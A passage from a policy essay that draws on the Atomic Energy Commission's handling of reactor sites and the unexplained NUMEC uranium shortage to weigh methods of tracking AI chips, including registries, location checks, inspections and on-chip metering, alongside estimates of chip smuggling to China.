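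The reactor sites fared worse. The AEC forecast that Hanford would lose about 24 percent of its 8,300 jobs, in an area where three-quarters of all employment depended on the site. Closing one of the two reactor complexes entirely would have been cheaper, but the commissioners alternated closures between Hanford and Savannah River, in South Carolina, partly to spread the economic damage and partly to keep both able to return to full production. The AEC also set up an office to help the affected towns, and Congress let it lease land at Hanford to new employers. A private owner would have had less reason to do any of this, and would probably have closed the older complex.

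Taxpayers bore nearly all the cost of the idle capacity because Union Carbide and Goodyear, which ran the diffusion plants, had not invested in them. The government's loss on enrichment turned out to be temporary, mostly by luck, because nuclear power stations came to need the capacity that the AEC had overbuilt for weapons. By mid-1974 the plants had so many commitments that they could not accept new orders, according to a document in the Ford Library. A $1 billion program to raise their capacity by 60 percent was already under way.

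Surplus chips would lose their value too quickly to be held ten years for a second use. The government might pay for $730 billion of data centers and then need 40 percent less than it had built. If chips and servers made up two-thirds of the cost and lasted five years, the idle part would lose about $39 billion of its value each year. As a share of the economy, that annual loss is a little under half of what the AEC invested each year in all its facilities during the expansion. If demand recovered in year six, the government would have to buy most of the equipment again.

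The companies' shareholders and lenders now bear most of this risk. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to leases, buildings, energy and equipment, with some obligations lasting decades, according to the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (*شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 2026). If they have misjudged demand, they will absorb the losses, and customers may get cheap computing for a while. Under public ownership, the losses would fall on the federal budget, and members of Congress from the affected districts would press to keep the sites open, as the AEC did with its reactors.

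Even with private ownership, the public bears some risk, because other electricity customers can end up paying for power stations and transmission lines a utility built for a data center that closes early or never opens. The OVEC agreement dealt with this problem fairly well. The AEC committed itself for 25 years, and the sponsoring utilities agreed on what would happen to the power it didn't use. Regulators could require the same kind of commitment from data-center companies without the government owning any chips.

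## Counting nuclear material and the missing uranium at NUMEC

Enriched uranium was still federal property when it left the AEC's diffusion plants, but after 1954 more of it went to private factories that made reactor fuel. To check that none was missing, the AEC relied on material accountancy, which compares records of how many kilograms a factory should have with the amount actually found there. At NUMEC's factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania, the records listed far more uranium than anyone could find, and nobody has fully explained the difference.

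### How a material balance works

An accountant at a fuel plant calculates the book inventory by starting with the amount of nuclear material found at the last physical count, adding receipts, and subtracting shipments and measured or estimated losses, such as uranium in waste water. Workers then weigh and sample all the nuclear material in the plant, including scrap, to get the physical inventory. The book inventory minus the physical inventory is the material unaccounted for (MUF).

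Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 1,000, ships 950 and records 6 as lost in waste. A year-end count finds 81 kilograms.

Book inventory = 40 + 1,000 − 950 − 6 = 84 kg

MUF = 84 − 81 = 3 kg

The 3 kilograms may be stuck in the pipes, may have gone down the drain in water that nobody sampled properly, or may have been stolen. They may also never have existed, if someone misread a scale. MUF is whatever remains after every known explanation, so the number alone can't show which of these happened. MUF can also be negative. In 1964, AEC inspectors found more uranium at Apollo than some of the plant's accounts recorded, a sign of bad measurement.

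Measurement error grows with the amount of material a plant handles. The chemical analysis at Apollo was precise to about 0.16 percent in routine work, according to *Control Over Enriched Uranium*, the AEC Division of Nuclear Materials Management's report of a 1965 survey. If the plant in the example receives its 1,000 kilograms in 100 equal batches, a random error of that size is about 16 grams per batch. Random errors partly cancel, so the error in the total grows only with the square root of the number of batches, to about 160 grams. A bias does not cancel, so if the plant overstates all its receipts by 0.16 percent and measures its shipments correctly, its books will show 1.6 kilograms that never existed.

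With ten times as many batches, the random error rises to about half a kilogram and the bias to 16 kilograms, even if the plant never holds more uranium at one time than before. The bias is then about two-thirds of the 25 kilograms needed for a first-generation bomb. The managers of a large plant can therefore account for more than 99.8 percent of their uranium without being able to rule out a serious theft.

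To find out where a loss occurred, managers divide the plant into material balance areas, which might be rooms, process steps or departments. Every transfer between areas needs a document, and each area has its own count and balance. If the books balance everywhere except in scrap recovery, investigators know to look there. Frequent counts help narrow down the date of the loss. For transfers between plants, the AEC required a form signed by both the shipper and the receiver, who had to resolve any disagreement or take it to a referee.

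### The 1955 decision to rely on the uranium's value

The AEC imposed detailed accounting systems on the contractors that ran its plants, but not on private licensees. The General Accounting Office (1967), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced this difference to 1955, when the AEC was writing its first licensing rules and decided that requirements for accountability and physical security were unnecessary. The AEC reasoned that licensees, as "prudent businessmen", would take care of uranium because it was valuable and they would have to pay for any they lost. It also expected the law's severe criminal penalties to deter theft. Licensees had to keep records of what they received, held and transferred, but the AEC did not set standards for judging whether their record-keeping was good enough.

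This policy gave a company a reason not to waste uranium, but much less reason to find out where the wasted uranium had gone. If tracing a loss would cost more than the uranium was worth, a prudent businessman would pay for the uranium instead.

It was weaker still as a protection against theft. In 1966 the AEC valued highly enriched uranium at about $12,000 per kilogram of uranium-235, so the 25 kilograms needed for a bomb would have cost about $300,000. A foreign government could easily have paid that for a company willing to help it. According to minutes quoted in Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*, AEC staff told the commissioners that year, after the trouble at Apollo, that the system rested on "a presumption of honesty and financial responsibility" and might not reveal a deliberate, systematic diversion.

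The Atomic Energy Commission inspected its licensees' accounts mainly to make sure that it was paid. In a February 1966 letter to Congress, it explained that, unlike its surveys of its own plants, its surveys of licensees did not examine the nature and size of losses.

### The shortage at Apollo

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) was founded in 1957, and its president was Zalman Shapiro, a chemist who had helped develop the reactor for the first nuclear submarine. NUMEC owned the Apollo plant, where it turned uranium hexafluoride into compounds for reactor fuel and recovered uranium from scrap. The AEC still owned all the enriched uranium there in late 1965, a year after Congress had made private ownership legal.

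AEC officials knew early on that NUMEC kept poor accounts. In October 1960 they told the company to set up controls that would show where losses occurred. In 1961 they said the company met their requirements, but in 1962 a team from AEC headquarters reported that NUMEC's ledgers were incomplete and that it had made no physical count between March 1961 and May 1962. The AEC's New York office objected that the team was holding a private company to the standards of a government plant, and proposed "generally accepted business standards" instead. The General Accounting Office later said it knew of no such standards for nuclear material.

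In 1963, after a one-day visit, officials called NUMEC's progress "very commendable". A year later they warned the company that it might lose permission to receive and process uranium. A count in September 1964 came up 88 kilograms of uranium short on a single contract. The AEC put off the audit that should have followed so that NUMEC's new accountability representative could learn his job, and then canceled it because too much time had passed.

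That contract was with the Westinghouse Astronuclear Laboratory, which was developing fuel for a nuclear rocket. NUMEC had received about 1,013 kilograms of uranium-235 and delivered 713 in acceptable fuel particles, so it owed the AEC about 300. When NUMEC came to close the contract in the spring of 1965, the AEC did a count and found that 53 kilograms were missing. NUMEC replied that about 700 used air filters in storage contained a substantial amount. Until it could process the filters, it proposed to assume that they held the difference between its receipts and its shipments, which meant that the missing amount would always be zero. The AEC refused, and later measured only about 5 kilograms in the stored filters and combustible waste from the contract. NUMEC also dug up two waste pits, from which it eventually recovered 7.4 kilograms.

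In November 1965 a team from the Division of Nuclear Materials Management tried to draw up a balance for the plant's whole history.

| Uranium-235 at Apollo, 1957 to October 31, 1965 | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Received | 14,693 |
| Shipped | 13,993 |
| Found in the plant | 522 |
| **Total loss** | **178** |
| Discharged in liquid waste | 58.0 |
| Lost through exhaust stacks | 14.0 |
| Carried out on clothing and shoes | 5.0 |
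| Lost in accidents, mainly a vault fire | 3.0 |
| Left in the soil of a waste pit | 2.2 |
| In drums of liquid waste | 2.0 |
| **Known losses** | **84.2** |
| **Material unaccounted for** | **93.8** |

Several of the known losses were rough estimates. The team based the 5 kilograms for clothing and shoes on experience at a government plant in Oak Ridge, because NUMEC had no data. The team thought up to 15 kilograms more than the table shows might have left in the liquid waste, because workers had taken samples from a poor position in the tanks. Measurement error could explain some of the rest, but even a constant bias of 0.16 percent on all receipts would come to only about 24 kilograms.

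NUMEC's total loss was 1.21 percent of its receipts. The AEC's figures for four other companies ranged from 0.28 to 0.61 percent. At the highest of those rates, NUMEC would have lost about 90 kilograms instead of 178. The survey team nevertheless did not consider NUMEC's loss unexpectedly large, given the plant's unusual work and poor controls.

### Missing records and a cash settlement

NUMEC explained the Westinghouse shortage by saying that the uranium had gone back to the AEC under other contracts. The company recovered scrap from different customers one after another in the same equipment, without a full cleaning in between, and divided the product among them by formula. It had assumed that recovery lost 1.5 percent of the uranium, but two later jobs that it kept separate lost 4.1 and about 3 percent. NUMEC calculated that if the true loss on earlier jobs had been 3.5 percent, it had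 credited other customers with about 21 kilograms too much, some of which could have come from Westinghouse scrap. It added that the rocket fuel process was exceptionally dusty and might have lost 30 kilograms by itself.

There is physical evidence for the mixing. The General Accounting Office found that NUMEC had returned more uranium in total than it had received for the Westinghouse contract, but about 67 kilograms less uranium-235. The returned material must have included less enriched uranium from other jobs. Because mixing only moves a loss from one account to another, it can explain why so much of the shortage appeared under Westinghouse, but not where the plant's 93.8 kilograms went.

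The records were too poor for anyone to test the rest of the explanation. NUMEC had divided its plant into material balance areas, but it counted material for the plant as a whole, so it could not tell how much each area had lost. Foremen collected the slips recording internal transfers, and some were lost or thrown away before anyone entered them in the ledger. When the AEC team asked for production records, it learned that supervisors had inadvertently destroyed many of them during a "clean up" campaign at the time of a strike in early 1964.

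The financial side was much easier to settle, and the AEC received the value of its uranium without learning where the uranium was. In November 1965 NUMEC accepted a bill of $1,134,849 for the uranium it still owed on the Westinghouse contract. Over the next year it returned material worth about $301,000 and paid the rest. Including use charges and interest, it paid about $929,000 in cash for a final shortage of about 67 kilograms. The General Accounting Office considered this reasonable protection for the government's financial interest.

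By the end of 1966, NUMEC's reported losses since 1957 had reached about 260 kilograms, or 1.2 percent of receipts. The General Accounting Office found no evidence of diversion, but it blamed the AEC's 1955 policy for leaving the losses unexplained. It also criticized the AEC for making suggestions when it could have enforced rules, and thought the AEC should have stationed an inspector at the plant.

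### Did the uranium go to Israel?

NUMEC had ties to Israel, which was developing nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Shapiro strongly supported Israel and knew several of its intelligence officials, and NUMEC had a joint company with the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission. The U.S. AEC did not independently check the quantities in the plant's foreign shipments. It compared the shipper's documents with the receiver's, which would not have exposed collusion between the shipper and receiver.

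The early inquiries did little to test the suspicion. In February 1966 the AEC told Congress that it had no evidence of a crime and saw no need for the FBI to investigate. FBI agents interviewed Shapiro that June about whether he should have registered as a foreign agent, but did not ask him about the missing uranium. In 1968 CIA director Richard Helms asked for an investigation of Shapiro's relationship with Israel. The FBI tapped Shapiro's telephone and documented his contacts, then ended its active inquiry in 1969. No attorney general ordered the FBI to investigate the disappearance itself until Edward Levi did so in 1976.

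Levi acted after Carl Duckett, a senior CIA official, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in a briefing that the CIA believed the uranium had gone to Israel. McTiernan, Nelson and colleagues (1978), in *Inquiry Into Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations*, asked people who had attended the briefing what they made of it. Most thought it was inconclusive, and one commissioner described a series of hypotheses, each built on another. But the NRC's former general counsel thought there was a strong circumstantial case if the CIA's information was accurate.

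Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner at the time, became convinced that Israel had stolen the uranium. Gilinsky and Mattson (2014) make the case in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* They point to the unusually high loss rate, the lax security, the owners' ties to Israel, and Israel's need for highly enriched uranium before it had enough plutonium. They also cite a visit to NUMEC in September 1968 by four Israelis with intelligence connections. One of them, Rafi Eitan, later ran Jonathan Pollard, an American who spied for Israel. NUMEC told the AEC that the visitors had come to discuss plutonium-powered electric generators. The visit suggests that Israeli intelligence was interested in the company, but it took place three years after the AEC had found the shortage.

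The CIA's most important evidence is a sample of enriched uranium that it reportedly collected near Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona. Former officials described the uranium as coming from the AEC's Portsmouth plant. Mattson reports that it was 97.7 percent uranium-235, a level that only Portsmouth produced and that the United States used only in naval reactor fuel. NUMEC processed uranium of this kind. The enriched uranium that the United States had legally sent to Israel was 93 percent, according to Mattson. If the measurement is right, it is hard to explain innocently, but it would show which plant enriched the uranium, not which factory it disappeared from. As of 2016, the CIA had not released the laboratory results.

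One alleged eyewitness, a former employee, told the FBI in 1980 that he had seen workers at Apollo load canisters onto a truck in the spring of 1965. He said that Shapiro was present and that the shipping papers named Israel as the destination. He also said that the canisters were of a type normally used for highly enriched uranium, and that a manager had threatened to fire him if he talked. He came forward fifteen years after the event, during a dispute with the plant's new owner. Shapiro, who died in 2016, denied any diversion in a 1977 FBI interview, and prosecutors never charged him.

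The case for ordinary losses is also substantial. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Information on Missing Special Nuclear Material* (1973) concluded that the uranium had left as underestimated waste or remained in equipment, pipes and filters. In a separate answer in the same document, the AEC said that the manufacturers of plutonium fuel for another reactor could not account for about 6 of 750 kilograms, or 0.8 percent, which it considered within the expected range for a new type of fuel. NUMEC's unexplained loss up to October 1965 was a slightly smaller share, 0.64 percent of its receipts.

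Losses at Apollo also continued at about the same rate under AEC observation. From November 1965 to the end of 1966, the plant received roughly 7,060 kilograms of uranium-235 and lost about 82 kilograms, or 1.2 percent. During part of that time, an AEC inspector observed scrap recovery on selected shifts. A wasteful process would be expected to lose a steady percentage, but a careful thief could also have kept losses steady to avoid detection.

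Evidence from the cleanup partly supports both sides. According to NRC figures reported by Mattson, the difference between the books and the physical counts had reached 463 kilograms by the time Apollo stopped processing highly enriched uranium in 1978. Workers recovered 95 kilograms while taking the plant apart, and measurements suggested that another 31 kilograms were in the walls and floors. So more than a quarter of the missing uranium had been in the building, but about 337 kilograms were still missing.

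The Energy Department's figures, which differ slightly, put 269 kilograms of the loss in the years up to 1968 and only 76 afterward. This drop could mean that theft stopped or that accounting and housekeeping improved. The later totals are hard to compare with the 93.8 kilograms of 1965 because it is unclear how much known waste they include. Not all of the early loss was bomb-grade. The Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that the 178 kilograms of uranium-235 came from material ranging from slightly to fully enriched, but Mattson describes all of it as highly enriched.

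The General Accounting Office reexamined the case in 1978 and could not say whether a diversion had occurred. It complained that the CIA and the FBI had refused it documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. Charles Keller, who had led the AEC's outside checks of NUMEC's accounts, told the FBI his gut feeling was that most of the uranium had been lost through sloppy operations. But he also said that if he were planning to steal nuclear material, he would choose this kind of plant. The accounts probably cannot settle the question. Theft is possible, and the CIA's sample, if genuine, makes it a serious possibility, but the same bad bookkeeping that would have made theft easy could also have produced the shortage without one.

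### New rules, and the limits of title

In 1966 the AEC told its survey teams to start examining the causes of licensees' losses. In January 1967 it approved rules requiring companies that held more than a minimum amount of nuclear material to write down their accounting procedures, submit them to the AEC and make a physical count at least once a year.

NUMEC's next counts showed why written procedures were necessary. The AEC rejected the company's inventory for September 1966, partly because it left out about 590 items in one building, mostly filters and combustible waste. NUMEC's managers said they had expected the AEC to measure these items, but the AEC, which owned the uranium, had planned only spot checks and left the rest to NUMEC.

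The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required a count every two months for significant quantities of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and generally every six months for low-enriched uranium. Less material passes through a plant in two months than in a year, so less measurement error builds up between counts. In the earlier example, the 1.6-kilogram bias would be less than 0.3 kilograms per count. Investigators also have a shorter period to search. Over a year, a small bias could still add up to the same total, and a patient thief could still steal as much, which is one reason the NRC combined accounting with physical security.

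Even the government's national figures were unreliable. In August 1977 the NRC and the Energy Department's predecessor published data on missing nuclear material that differed from what they had earlier given Congress. The General Accounting Office's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978) found that the earlier figures had mixed low-enriched with highly enriched uranium and included items that were not MUF at all. The Energy Department later drew up a national balance in *Highly Enriched Uranium*. It subtracted everything that had left the stock from everything that had entered it, and compared the result with the actual inventory. The removals included nuclear tests, exports and past inventory differences. Including those differences is a sensible way to correct the books, but it counts uranium that nobody could find as uranium that had left the stock.

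Title gave the AEC a right to payment and, under the Westinghouse contract, a right to take back its uranium, but it did not show where the uranium was. The AEC's power to demand better accounts came from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let it write rules for anyone who held fissile material, whether or not the AEC owned it. If anything, ownership may have made the AEC complacent, because a company seemed to be under control if it had to pay for its losses.

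Some of the difficulty applied only to powders, liquids and gases. Robert Fri, who headed one of the AEC's successor agencies, told Congress in 1977 that inventory accounting could not rule out theft unless it dealt only with "piece parts" that people could count. AI chips can be counted this way, so a chip registry would avoid most of the measurement error, but someone would still have to record every transfer and check that the chips were there.

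## Tracking AI chips

AI chips are separate objects with serial numbers, and they can't evaporate, stick to a filter or wash down a drain. If the records list 10,000 chips and an inspector finds 9,998, the inspector can use the serial numbers to identify the missing two. But owners can resell chips, rent them to strangers over a network, or ship them abroad in ordinary freight. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers containing advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The paperwork described them as "computer components".

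To control chips, an owner or regulator needs to know four things about each one: that it exists, who owns it, where it is, and what people are using it for. A physical inventory can establish that a chip exists and where it is, at least on the day of the count, but not how it is used. Ownership has to be established from documents, because a chip looks the same whoever owns it.

Inspectors can also check chips by sampling. If 3 percent of a customer's chips are missing, a random sample of 100 serial numbers has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. By contrast, a sample of uranium powder shows how enriched the powder is, but not whether someone has removed a kilogram. But inspectors need a complete list of the chips the customer should have before they can draw a sample.

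### The main proposals

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten ways of checking on exported chips, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates twenty mechanisms for governing chips in general. The table combines their findings on the four most important methods.

| Method | What it shows | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | The last recorded owner and site of each chip | Mainly reporting by sellers and owners | Needs engineering but no new research |
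| Location check over a network | The greatest distance a chip can be from a known server | Under $1 million to develop, $2.5–12.5 million a year to run | Working prototype |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | High, mainly labor and travel | In use |
| On-chip metering | How much computation a chip performs | Under 1 percent of the chip's area, plus years of development | No working prototype |

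Belfield would start with unique identifiers and a registry, then add random audits, and only later require special hardware. The registry would open an entry when a chip leaves the factory, update it after every sale or move, and close it when the chip is destroyed. A chip's initial entry is the easiest to get right, since fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make advanced chips in 2023.

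After that, the chips are harder to track. Nvidia sells some directly to users and others through server makers and distributors, who supply many small resellers around the world. Under US export rules, Nvidia is responsible for what a reseller does only if Nvidia knew of a planned diversion or ignored warning signs. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every foreign government would help a US registry follow these resales. A domestic registry would be much easier to start, because five companies own most of the world's AI compute and could report their holdings.

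*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues for concentrating on chips rather than data centers. Data centers are large and hard to move, but secret ones may be hard to find, and better distributed training methods could let many small sites work as one large cluster.

The Bureau of Industry and Security could test a chip registry by choosing serial numbers at random and giving the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Nobody does this yet, but Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective. The checks should not disrupt data centers much, since they already replace failed chips. One US supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of its 1,056 advanced chips a year. But the embassies and consulates would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a fake chip.

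### Checking location by the speed of light

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server whose position is known. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has made a round trip, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away and cannot be in mainland China. A slow answer proves very little, because network congestion can delay a reply from a nearby chip. The method can confirm that a chip is in an approved area, but it can't locate a missing chip.

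The method also doesn't work while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse, which is when smugglers are likely to move it. Someone with enough control over the network or the servers could distort the timing. Despite these weaknesses, the method is cheap enough to be worth using even if it caught only careless smugglers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the total cost at less than $1 million over several years, which is even lower than the figure in the table.

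The answer also has to come from the right chip. Advanced chips identify themselves with a secret key stored inside them, and an attacker who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences that affect how it runs a test program. They tested 24 Nvidia H200s and matched 98.8 percent of single runs to the correct chip. When they ran the program twice and used the better match, they identified every chip.

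This is promising but a long way from a system for millions of chips. The test program takes about 2.9 seconds, and a 1 percent variation in that time would create 29 milliseconds of uncertainty, enough for a signal to travel about 4,350 kilometers each way. Tee and Happel recognize that timing has to be consistent, and say further work must also show whether the fingerprints stay stable as chips age, move and change temperature.

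### Inspectors and dummy servers

On-site inspection is the most familiar method and, in Avellar and Grunewald's ratings, one of the most effective. Inspectors visit a data center, compare serial numbers with the records and photograph the equipment. Video inspections cost less but give the people being inspected more control over what the inspector sees.

An inspection that only counts labeled servers can be fooled by replicas. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators prepared for an inspection by setting out non-working replicas, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers they had already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald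 recommend checking that the equipment runs, which would expose non-working replicas.

Inspectors also lack a good book inventory. The license applications and export filings the Bureau holds show how much a customer has received over time, but the Bureau's general record-keeping rules don't require customers to log what they hold now. Only some approved foreign data centers have to keep such logs and report twice a year. For most customers, the Bureau can't draw up a balance, because it has records of receipts but not of onward shipments, and no physical count.

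Even a perfect count covers only the places inspectors know about. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on inspecting individual nuclear facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program. It later began using a much wider range of information about each country. For chips, this information would include trade data and factory output.

### Estimates of smuggling to China

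Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide by then, according to Epoch AI, so the smuggled share was about 3.3 percent, with a range of 1.5 to 8 percent.

Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways and combined the results. The first started with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that, according to indictments and press investigations, went missing or left legitimate channels. Epoch AI reduced this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators had detected about a quarter of the trade, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number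 of chips each sold and added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers, which gave 700,000.

The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Two cases, Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the chips in the documented allegations. If prosecutors or journalists have misjudged either case, the total could change substantially.

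Earlier estimates are similar but only partly independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the number at about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and Epoch AI modeled its dealer calculation on that work. Counts based on shipping documents are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, and said its findings almost certainly understated the problem.

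Customs statistics suggest that it was right. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese and Malaysian customs keep separate records, whereas the AEC's shippers and receivers had to sign the same form, and the $3.2 billion difference alone does not prove that chips were smuggled.

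The estimated share of smuggled chips is nearly three times NUMEC's 1.2 percent loss of uranium, but the two percentages measure different things. NUMEC's figure came from a material balance at one plant and included known waste, and the loss may have involved no theft. The chip figure estimates deliberate smuggling as a share of world sales. Most of the smuggled chips probably never appeared as a loss in anyone's accounts, because the maker sold them and a customer paid for them.

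Megaspeed offers a closer parallel to MUF. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia cataloged only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves some 50,000, or 37 percent, unaccounted for. They may not be in China, and Epoch AI's model allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none.

### Law and enforcement in late 2026

The main tracking bill in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. In mid-November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defense authorization act, and a final text was expected in December.

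The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) says Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including network location checks and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that periodic audits need not be random or unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that this gap is serious.

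The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but it has confirmed that it is developing location software that uses signal delays. The software will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips, and customers can choose whether to install it.

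The bill covers only exported chips, so it would do little to help a government that wanted to own chips. The federal government would need a separate law to list the chips in the United States, where most AI compute is.

Other rules control shipments without tracking the chips afterward. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of US-origin AI chips since 2025, and in October 2026 it intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the US Commerce Department has announced a license requirement for advanced chips sent to five countries, with an exception for US-headquartered companies.

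The Bureau of Industry and Security has few resources for this work. CNAS found that the Bureau's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while its duties grew. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the whole Bureau in fiscal 2027, about 0.1 percent of what Nvidia's data-center business earns in a year at its latest rate. Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not be enough.

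Prosecutors have still brought some large cases. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026). *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which the alleged smugglers used much the same route, with shell companies and false paperwork. Courts have not yet reached a verdict on many of the accusations in these cases.

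### Applying the AEC's experience

The AEC approved written accounting rules for its licensees only after NUMEC's uranium had gone missing. Rules for chips will also come too late for those already smuggled. But a late start matters less for chips than for uranium, because old chips go out of date and, at recent growth rates, a registry of only new chips would soon include most of the total.

The AEC also relied heavily on NUMEC's own records. Governments now get much of their information about chips from the companies that sell them, and Nvidia would run the servers in its own location system. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the sale of 130 advanced servers to Chinese customers, and called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). US officials have reportedly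 found gaps in Nvidia's own checks as well, according to Dent's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (2026). This is a good reason to have someone else verify the records, though it doesn't show that Nvidia approved of smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using independent auditors accredited by the Bureau, but no such system exists yet.

A cloud company that reported only a national total would repeat NUMEC's mistake of counting only for the plant as a whole. It could hide a shortage by moving chips to whichever site inspectors would visit next. Each data center should have its own inventory and a record of every transfer, and inspectors should sometimes count several sites on the same day.

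Finally, the AEC expected companies to take care of uranium because it was valuable. This assumption is even worse for chips, because the owner may smuggle them. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so their value gives an owner a reason to sell them illegally as well as to protect them from thieves. Federal title would make such a sale theft of government property, which might deter some borrowers, but officials would still have to discover the sale.

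### Who is using the chips

Unlike with plutonium, knowing who possesses a chip does not show who is using it. Most frontier developers rent their chips, so even a complete registry would list those chips under cloud companies' names. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Cloud companies know much more than a registry would. They already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long so they can bill for them. Researchers have trained software to recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. Auditors could check the billing records against each data center's capacity. They would also have to find out who controls each account, since one customer could spread its work over several providers.

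On-chip metering would measure computation without relying on the cloud company. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit would hold an allowance that shrinks with every operation. When the allowance ran out, the circuit would block part of the chip's work until an authority renewed it. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If work began now, the chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Even then, the meter would show how much a chip had computed, but not who the computation was for or what its purpose was.

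Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center logs what its chips do and tries to show that too few chip-hours are left for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would check the log, perhaps by rerunning some of the work. This resembles a material balance and has the same weakness, because even a small percentage unaccounted for in a very large total can matter.

A company with a million chips has about 8.8 billion chip-hours a year. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 0.8 percent of that total. Even if the company accounted for 99 percent of its chip-hours, a slightly better record than NUMEC's with uranium, the other 1 percent would be enough to train a frontier model if those hours fell on the same group of chips.

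## How private title returned, 1954 to 1998

Registries, inspections and meters would work as well on private chips as on federal ones, so a government that wants to own chips has to show that ownership would let it do something a license would not. The nuclear program is close to a test of whether ownership makes such a difference, because reactor fuel moved from federal to private ownership between 1964 and 1973 while the same agency kept regulating it.

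### Private reactors and leased fuel

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own power reactors under license. Reactors make plutonium, so Congress exempted licensed plants from the rule that the AEC must own any plant able to produce fissile material. The federal government kept title to all fissile material in the country, which Congress declared in the Act to be "essential to the common defense and security".

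A utility therefore had to lease its fuel. The AEC supplied enriched uranium and could charge for its use. The plutonium that formed in the fuel belonged to the government, which paid the utility a "fair price" for producing it. When setting that price, the AEC had to consider the plutonium's value to the government, which used it mainly in weapons. The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) announced the price to holders of permits for classified information, so other companies could not work out what a reactor might earn.

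The AEC had a lot of freedom in setting the price of fuel. The law required it to charge for fuel in commercial reactors, and for the uranium they consumed, but made the charge optional for research. By the end of 1964, the AEC had issued no commercial reactor licenses (Atomic Energy Commission, 1965). It had licensed every power reactor as a research project because it had never formally found that any type was of "practical value".

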